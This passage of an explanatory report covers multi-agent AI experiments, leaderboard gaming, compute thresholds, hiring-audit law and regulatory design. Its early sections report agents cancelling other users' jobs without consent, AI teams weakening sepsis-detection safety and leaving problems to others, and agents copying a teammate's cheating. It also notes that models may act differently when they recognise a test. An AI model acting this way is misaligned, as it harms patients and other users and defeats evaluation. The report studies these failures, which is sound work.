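| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a special request. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

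The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, especially in larger groups. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, 66% acted in groups of four but only 10% in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent. Sessions where this happened usually scored higher, so a group could do better by treating some of its members badly. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often hadn't received it before paying.

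Some of these failures weren't sensible even for the individual user, since an agent that does nothing doesn't help its own user. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests at once. In real life, people may not want to share their plans with a common agent or let it decide whose work matters most.

No single remedy worked everywhere. Adding a lead agent improved use of the computing budget, but letting only a lead agent pay barely helped with group orders. In reruns of failed orders with Opus 5, 73% honoured the request when the system blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without this check. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the team's score from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from missing rules and procedures, which people can supply.

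### Safety as someone else's job

Agents can also fail as a group when they all work for the same user. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents tended to leave safety to others, whereas Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheating. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Catching that many would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

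With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Missing more cases also made the teams' software cheaper, so the teams weren't worse by every standard.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem or treated it as someone else's. The gap averaged 24 points across the models but shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This adjustment alone can't prove the cause, because runs with more testing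 may have differed in other ways.

Stronger evidence comes from changing who was responsible. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points. When the manager also provided a written safety specification, the gain was 32 points. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

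On a second task, recommending news while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the results less well on this task. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

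### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies can likewise make their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. Several have published frameworks that describe which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous, and some make exceptions for competition. Anthropic's 2024 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones and created a serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "more protective". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says that some measures will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

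In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

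That argument is strongest if rivals would carry on regardless. Critics reply that each company judges for itself whether its rivals have fallen short, and that these clauses weaken a promise just when it becomes hard to keep. If every company has such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

In game theory, though, a conditional promise such as "I will test if you do" can sustain testing in both versions of the release game, provided that each company can see what the other is doing. The danger is that one company wrongly concludes that the other has cut corners and stops testing. If each of two companies has an independent 5% chance of making this mistake in each round, the chance that neither makes it in ten rounds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

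The effects of a mistake depend on whether the responses to it can be reversed. Calvano and colleagues point out that permanent retaliation against price cuts would have left their pricing algorithms stuck retaliating, because one of them would eventually have cut its price while experimenting. A clause that states when stricter safeguards will return is therefore more robust to mistakes than one that only allows a company to relax them. Outside checks on each company's testing would make mistakes less likely.

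### Whether competition corrects these failures

Users may abandon AI systems that cooperate badly, and regulators may reject them. Trivedi and colleagues accept that this kind of selection can produce cooperation, but only under conditions that they think AI often fails to meet, so these problems may still need special attention.

Cooperation is more likely to evolve when the same parties meet repeatedly and can recognise each other. Trivedi and colleagues observe that AI systems often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries. They accept that competition between groups led language-model agents to cooperate in one experiment, but point out that the experiment had repeated meetings, known partners and fixed rules. Yet their own example of pricing algorithms largely involves repeated dealings between known parties. Two petrol stations on the same road compete every day,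 which makes it possible for them to keep prices high. The few companies building the most advanced models also know each other well, which gives some reason to hope that they can cooperate on testing.

Parties also need reputations and ways to punish bad behaviour. A developer can retrain a system or release it through a shell company, so its past record may be a poor guide to what it will do next. This problem is worse with an unknown agent in an online market than with a large company that keeps its name.

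Selection has to remove faulty AI systems before they do too much harm. A traveller whose agent ignores a request can try another service for the next trip. A hospital may take much longer to discover that its software misses sepsis cases, and patients will die in the meantime.

Markets work best when bargaining is easy. AI agents can easily exchange messages, but that doesn't guarantee useful bargaining. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because they could still read shared notes.

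People sharing a resource should also know what each of them is entitled to. The researchers sharing a computing budget had no fixed shares, so their agents were free to cancel each other's jobs. Fixed shares could prevent that, but would waste capacity unless researchers with urgent work could get extra capacity from those with less to do.

The remaining condition is that harm to outsiders stays manageable. A company that sells agents for group bookings has a reason to make the agents read their messages, because its own customers suffer when the agents don't. Sellers have no such reason to give up software that raises their margins, because buyers pay the higher prices. A new seller can still help buyers by entering the market and undercutting the others, but margins rose in the German markets where every station had adopted the software.

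## How AI companies respond to tests, legal thresholds and audits

Where competition doesn't protect the public, researchers and governments can use tests, laws and audits, and companies respond to those too. Suppose a city requires any bank that scores more than 10,000 loan applicants a year by computer to publish an annual discrimination audit. A bank could make its lending fairer, which would be genuine improvement. It also has four other options:

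- Optimise the measure. The bank builds 20 versions of its model and sends the auditor whichever does best on the auditor's sample.
- Stay outside the rule's scope. It splits its lending between two subsidiaries with 8,000 applicants each.
- Comply on paper. It publishes the audit on a web page that no applicant will find.
- Change the rule. It persuades the city to raise the limit to 100,000 applicants.

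Splitting the bank and hiding the audit are examples of strategic compliance: meeting the letter of a rule, or avoiding its scope, while largely continuing the conduct it targets. But the bank may have opened a second subsidiary to serve another region, and it may believe that the limit is too low. Outsiders usually see only what a company did, not why. To judge a case, they have to work out what else would be true if an innocent explanation were correct, and check whether it is.

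### Picking the best score on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. Journalists and AI companies watch the ranking closely, so a high place is valuable to a company selling a new model.

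Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many versions at once, and that only the version a company chose to release needed to appear on the leaderboard. The researchers sampled votes from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

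Choosing the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the versions are equally good. Imagine a company with several copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Only a limited number of people vote on each copy, so each has an even chance of scoring 1190 or 1210. A single copy scores 1200 on average. With two copies, both score 1190 a quarter of the time, and otherwise the company has a 1210 to publish:

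¼ × 1190 + ¾ × 1210 = 1205

With five copies, the expected score is about 1209. A rival that submits one model with a true score of 1204 would score lower on average, even though its model is better.

Real scores can be more than 10 points from the true value. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best score from two versions averages 0.56σ above the mean, the best from 10 averages 1.54σ above, and the best from 50 averages 2.25σ above.

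Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which operates the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

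LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena argues that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new visitors vote.

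Under a bell curve, the size of the gain depends heavily on the spread, σ. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a σ of about 65, compared with about 27 for a gain of 50 points from 20 versions and only about 5 for a gain of 11 points from 50 versions. Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in quality as well as luck, while LMArena's estimate seems to concern luck alone. Fresh votes will remove the gain that came from luck, but any real difference in how much voters like a model will remain.

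It is unclear whether pleasing voters is bad. According to The Decoder, LMArena sees pre-release testing as a legitimate way to find out which version best suits users. If that is right, companies should release the version that earned the score, and whatever helps a model do well on the site should also make it better at other things.

Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes how a version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on LMArena with long, lively answers full of emojis. The version Meta released to the public wrote more concisely. Meta had openly labelled the high-scoring version as experimental, but many users assumed the ranking applied to the model they could use.

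When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with an AI as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result still suggests that a model can learn what this style of test rewards without becoming much better in general.

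The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it published its policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could run several at once.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gives the site's rules as of 30 April 2026. Companies may still test several anonymous versions of a model and receive the results privately. If a company later releases one of them, the site marks that version's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A company that wants a score during an early public trial must confirm in writing that it will release an identical model. If the released model is different, the site removes it from the ranking.

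These changes address lucky scores and guard against a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private score and to limit each company to a set number of versions at a time, such as three. The 2026 rules include neither measure, so readers still can't tell whether a model was a company's only attempt or the best of 27.

A test can also mislead without any effort by the company, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

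### Compute thresholds and the incentive to stay below them

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to identify them before anyone knows exactly what they can do. The European Union and California both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵.

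That difference matters under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold ten times higher and adds a second threshold based on revenue.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
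| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

In the EU, crossing the line creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", which the developer can try to rebut.

Training compute is a convenient proxy because developers can estimate it before training begins. It was also a fairly good guide to ability when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, but it has since become less reliable.

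As researchers find more efficient ways to train, developers can build equally capable models while staying under a legal threshold for training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that needs 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁵ in two years and half that in three, so a new developer could then match it without exceeding the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on some of the large model's abilities with much less compute. And a model can become more capable by using more compute to answer each question, which a threshold for training compute doesn't count.

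A fixed threshold for training compute can miss a capable model that took little compute to train. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover more models that are no longer among the most powerful.

Developers have an incentive to stay just below a threshold because all of the duties begin there, while a model's ability changes very little. Suppose a model's error is proportional to its training compute to the power of −0.05. A developer that had planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the EU's presumption by cutting this by 10%, which would increase the model's error by only about 0.5%.

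Companies that modify other developers' models have a similar incentive. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a company usually takes on a model developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so it could stop at 30% to avoid them.

There is little evidence that companies have acted on these incentives. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) writes that firms break up their systems to avoid classification thresholds and spread their functions across jurisdictions, but he doesn't measure how often this happens. In a policy brief, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that compliance can rise while harm merely moves to places where regulators aren't looking. This is plausible, but he provides no data on it either.

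Economists who study taxes look for "bunching", an unusually large number of people with incomes just below the point where a higher tax rate begins. Researchers could look for the same pattern around a legal threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, with many models at 0.9 × 10²⁵ and few at 1.1 × 10²⁵. But few developers train models near the threshold, and many don't disclose how much compute they used. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by more than the gap between those two figures.

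Even clear bunching below a legal threshold could have causes other than the law. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and developers often have a fixed training budget. If a law caused the bunching, it should appear only after developers learned of the law, and it should be weaker among those who don't sell in Europe. The companies with the largest models are least able to stay below the threshold, because they would have to use far less compute than their rivals.

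### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 provides better evidence of how companies respond when they can decide for themselves whether a rule applies. The law covers employers that use AI for hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit and the employer gives the required notices. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

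The auditor must be independent, and the employer must publish the results every year. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If hiring software passes 50% of men and 35% of women to the next stage, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.7. Under a US federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. Its supporters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with poor results, and that employers would then choose fairer software.

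The city's definition of a tool covers software whose score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. The law can therefore apply to an employer that gives the score the most weight, but not to one that uses the same software and gives the score and an interview equal weight. Job applicants can't see how an employer weighs these factors.

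Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers counted 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. Only 11 of the 391 had published both documents in the form the researchers thought the law required.

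These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may not use such software, may have decided that the definition doesn't cover its software, may still be looking for an auditor, or may send its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Consumer Reports contacted the employers for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

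One employer told the researchers that it used software to score applicants elsewhere but avoided using it for jobs in New York. This is a documented case of an employer staying outside a rule's scope, but it isn't clearly a failure of the law. Some of the law's supporters may prefer no scoring software to software with a published audit, though the employer's choice did nothing for applicants in other cities.

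Surprisingly few of the impact ratios in the published audits, nine out of 386, were below 0.8. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people who work in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below 0.8. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website, though it may have stopped using the software. The published results could also look good because most hiring software treats groups fairly, or because employers dropped software that didn't.

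Employers with bad audit results have a good reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. The public may therefore see mostly favourable audits, much as visitors to Chatbot Arena see only the scores of the versions that companies release. The researchers say their data are consistent with this but do not prove it.

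Some of the published audits were of little use to applicants. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among unrelated legal notices. None of the audits explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. One employer published an audit along with a long statement that the law didn't cover its software. About 20% of the impact ratios were missing because a group made up less than 2% of the data, an omission the city's rules allow.

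### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller later audited how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller concluded that enforcement had been "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

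City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, only three reached the right office.

Applicants can complain only if they know that software has assessed them, so two complaints are weak evidence that nearly all employers were obeying the law. The Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced, says that applicants often don't know this. It adds that the city had particular trouble finding violations by employers that didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

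None of this proves that the employers were trying to evade the law. Some probably misunderstood a complicated definition, and others may never have heard of the law. A stronger test would be to inspect a random sample of employers, including those that say they are exempt, and record what software they use and how much weight they give it. Clear guidance should lead many of them to publish audits if confusion was the main cause, but guidance alone should change little if they were avoiding the law, and some might adjust how they describe the software's role. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement should now become stricter.

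### Europe delays its rules for high-risk AI

Companies can also try to change a rule before it affects them. The AI Act's longest list of duties concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or scoring loan applicants. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, publicly asked the EU for a two-year pause.

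The EU then amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval at the end of June 2026. The table gives the resulting timetable, based on the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

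| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Original bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules then in force |
| December 2026 | Bans added by the Digital Omnibus |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (16 months later than planned) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products (12 months later than planned) |

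Late technical standards are a good innocent explanation for the delay. The AI Act sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical detail. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. If the duties had taken effect on schedule, companies would have had to comply before knowing what regulators would accept.

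The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to when the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law fixes those two dates even if the standards are ready sooner, which guarantees companies the longest delay in the original proposal. This suggests that missing standards may not be the only reason for the delay. It doesn't prove that companies' lobbying was decisive, since fixed dates are also easier to plan for.

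The companies didn't get the full two-year delay they had asked for, and the EU also added restrictions. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the revision simplifies duties for smaller organisations but extends the law to intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. In her view, the EU has gained time without fixing the law.

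Because of the delay, until December 2027 employers across the EU can use hiring software without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, so nobody can measure how they respond to those duties before then. Companies will also have more time to seek further changes, and if the standards are still unfinished, they can cite that again.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and had been showing to members of Congress. The bill's rules would apply to Anthropic and its competitors.

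Under the bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack likely to cause $900 million in damage and no injuries would not meet the threshold. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

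Independent evaluators would check developers and their models and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft has no licences or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audits at the lowest price. This concern is reasonable because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can switch to another after a strict audit, even if no single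 payment depends on the result.

The critics' other main objection is that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department would have no power to set stricter standards later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

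Anthropic defended its draft AI safety bill. In Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson says the bill contains proposals Anthropic has promoted openly since June and calls them "sensible policies". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. He says that policymakers had asked what the proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft doesn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law.

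Cimino says the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to protect developers from abuse of the government's substantial power to block models. He accepts that the standard of proof mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. He says the damage thresholds came from California law and that it is probably time to reconsider them. He also promises to rewrite the provisions on state law, whose wording he called "not precise enough", so that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

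Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, doesn't think these changes go far enough. He argues that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to withdraw a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

The innocent explanation is that Anthropic was offering its expertise to lawmakers who had asked for it. Parts of the draft fit this well. The company copied the draft's damage thresholds from an existing law, and Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and the use of AI to automate AI research. A company that wanted only to escape regulation would have had little reason to add these provisions.

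The one-sided instructions to the court are harder to explain as a way to prevent abuse, because a provision meant only for that could have required the court to weigh both kinds of harm. The spokesperson's point that the general proposals were already public only partly answers the charge of secrecy, because the most strongly criticized provisions depend on exact wording, which outsiders saw only because someone leaked it. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the text within days of that criticism.

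## What a regulator that learns over time would need

A regulator usually takes much longer to correct a rule than Anthropic took to promise changes to its draft bill. It may not notice that the rule needs correcting, because the behaviour it observes is partly a response to the rule. If companies comply only because they fear inspections, the regulator will see few violations and may conclude that it can stop inspecting. Under learning governance, regulators try to avoid such mistakes by planning from the start how to measure a rule's effects and revise it.

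### How a regulator can cause a cycle of violations

Imagine a regulator that oversees 1,000 lenders. Complying with a fairness rule costs each lender 10 a year, and a lender pays a fine of 100 if an inspector catches it breaking the rule. If p is the chance of an inspection, complying is cheaper when

100p > 10

or when p is above 10%.

To save money, the regulator inspects 20% of lenders after a year with many violations and 5% after a year with few. Lenders take a year to notice a change, so they respond to the previous year's inspection rate.

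| Year | Share inspected | What lenders do | What the regulator does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Comply | Cuts inspections |
| 2 | 5% | Comply, still expecting 20% | Keeps inspections low |
| 3 | 5% | Violate | Raises inspections |
| 4 | 20% | Violate, still expecting 5% | Keeps inspections high |
| 5 | 20% | Comply | Cuts inspections |

Lenders break the rule in half of all years, but the reason isn't apparent from the regulator's records. At each inspection rate, lenders comply in one year and violate the rule in another. Comparing inspections with violations in the same year would therefore show no connection, even though inspections fully determine what these lenders do.

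The regulator could instead inspect 12% of lenders every year, chosen at random, whatever it found the year before. The expected fine would then be 12, so lenders would always comply. A minimum of 8% would achieve very little. Inspecting 12% takes 120 inspections a year, slightly fewer than the average of 125 in the cycle. The hard part is political, because the regulator has to keep paying for inspections that find nothing. Lenders also have to believe that the inspections will continue.

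### What random inspections reveal

Choosing lenders at random also gives the regulator an unbiased estimate of how common violations are. Suppose complying costs some lenders more than 12, and 100 of the 1,000 break the rule anyway. The 120 random inspections should find about 12 violations, which suggests a rate of 10%, give or take about five percentage points. If inspectors also follow up 80 tips and find 40 more violations, the combined figure is 52 out of 200, or 26%. That figure would rise whenever inspectors got better at choosing whom to visit, even if lenders broke the rule no more often.

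The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration listed workplaces with high injury rates, typically two to four times the national average, and often used a lottery to decide which to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces that were in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces the lottery picked had 3% fewer serious injuries over that year and the next three than those it didn't pick. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces picked, and each inspection prevented about 0.8 injuries. At $3,400 an inspection, the agency spent roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

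The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An earlier study, Levine, Toffel and Johnson's *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012), compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs (Levine 2012, testimony to a US House of Representatives committee). The federal sample is much larger, so 3% or 4% may be a safer guide to what inspections usually achieve. Without random selection, inspections could have appeared to cause injuries, because inspectors concentrate on dangerous workplaces.

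### Whose evidence reaches the regulator

Inspections also supply evidence that companies didn't choose to provide. The EU had little such evidence when it revised the AI Act less than two years after the law entered into force. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also says that the EU relaxed companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI because the duty didn't suit all companies and was a particular burden on smaller ones. Companies now only have to take measures to support AI training for their staff.

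This is mostly evidence about costs. Companies know what a rule costs them and have good reason to tell the regulator, while a person wrongly rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved. The high-risk duties hadn't taken effect, so nobody could measure their benefits. The revision may still have been right, but a regulator that hears much more about costs than benefits will tend to loosen its rules.

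The EU tightened the law where harm was easy to see. It justified the new ban on intimate deepfakes by citing the spread of "nudification" apps since the original law. It also let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. This could produce better evidence about discrimination, though with some loss of privacy.

### Introducing a rule in stages

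Random inspections can show what enforcement does, but to learn what the rule itself does, a regulator needs to see what happens without it. It can introduce the rule in some places first. Suppose a country wants lenders to explain every refusal. It picks half of its regions at random to start this year, and the others start next year. Independent checks find that wrongful refusals fall from 8% to 5% in the early regions and from 8% to 7% in the late ones. The estimated effect is

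(5 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −2 percentage points

because refusals would apparently have fallen by one point anyway.

People in the late regions wait a year for a protection that others already have. That wait is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the rule works. Companies can also distort the comparison. If lenders move their riskiest products to the late regions, outcomes there get worse and the rule looks more effective than it is. The rule looks less effective than it is if lenders in those regions prepare for it early.

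The AI Act also takes effect in stages, but each stage applies to all the companies it covers at once. All employers that use hiring software will face the high-risk duties on the same day, so there will be no similar group in the EU to compare them with. Too few companies develop the most advanced models for a comparison between them to be useful. A regulator could still randomise when it carries out inspections, or which safety tests it repeats.

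Paz recommends simulating companies' reactions before introducing a rule, and treating the rule as a hypothesis to test and revise. Simulations cost little money to run and can reveal a loophole nobody had considered, but they can't show how often companies will use it.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Regulators often rely on auditors whom companies choose and pay, as in New York's law on hiring software. The Indian state of Gujarat began using this arrangement for polluting factories in 1996, with apparently strict safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an inaccurate auditor's licence. Yet plants typically paid less for an audit than all the required measurements would have cost.

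Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. For half of the plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat some of the readings. Each had a 20% chance of a repeat.
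- In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new arrangement cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both arrangements reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

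This is unusually strong evidence because the study measured the effects on the pollution itself as well as on the auditors' reports. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Repeating an AI audit is also harder than measuring the same chimney twice, because the second team would need access to the same version of the model and the two teams would have to agree on what to test.

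*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains why paying auditors for each fault they find can fail. It studies a proposed market in which the government licenses private regulators and every AI company has to use one. A regulator can spend 1 unit on good tools that catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch nobody. Companies can see which option the regulator has chosen before they decide how careful to be.

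A "bounty" pays the regulator 1.2 for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" payment gives it 1.2 in any case, but the government takes the money back if the regulator missed something. The table shows what the regulator has left after paying for its tools. (Companies compete in pairs, and if both are unsafe, the regulator keeps the vigilant payment only if it catches both.)

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
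|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row describes companies that respond to the regulator. Good tools make them behave safely, so the regulator finds no faults and collects no bounty. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator still wouldn't collect it. Under the vigilant payment, the regulator earns money for keeping companies safe, so the tools are worth buying as long as the payment is more than 1.

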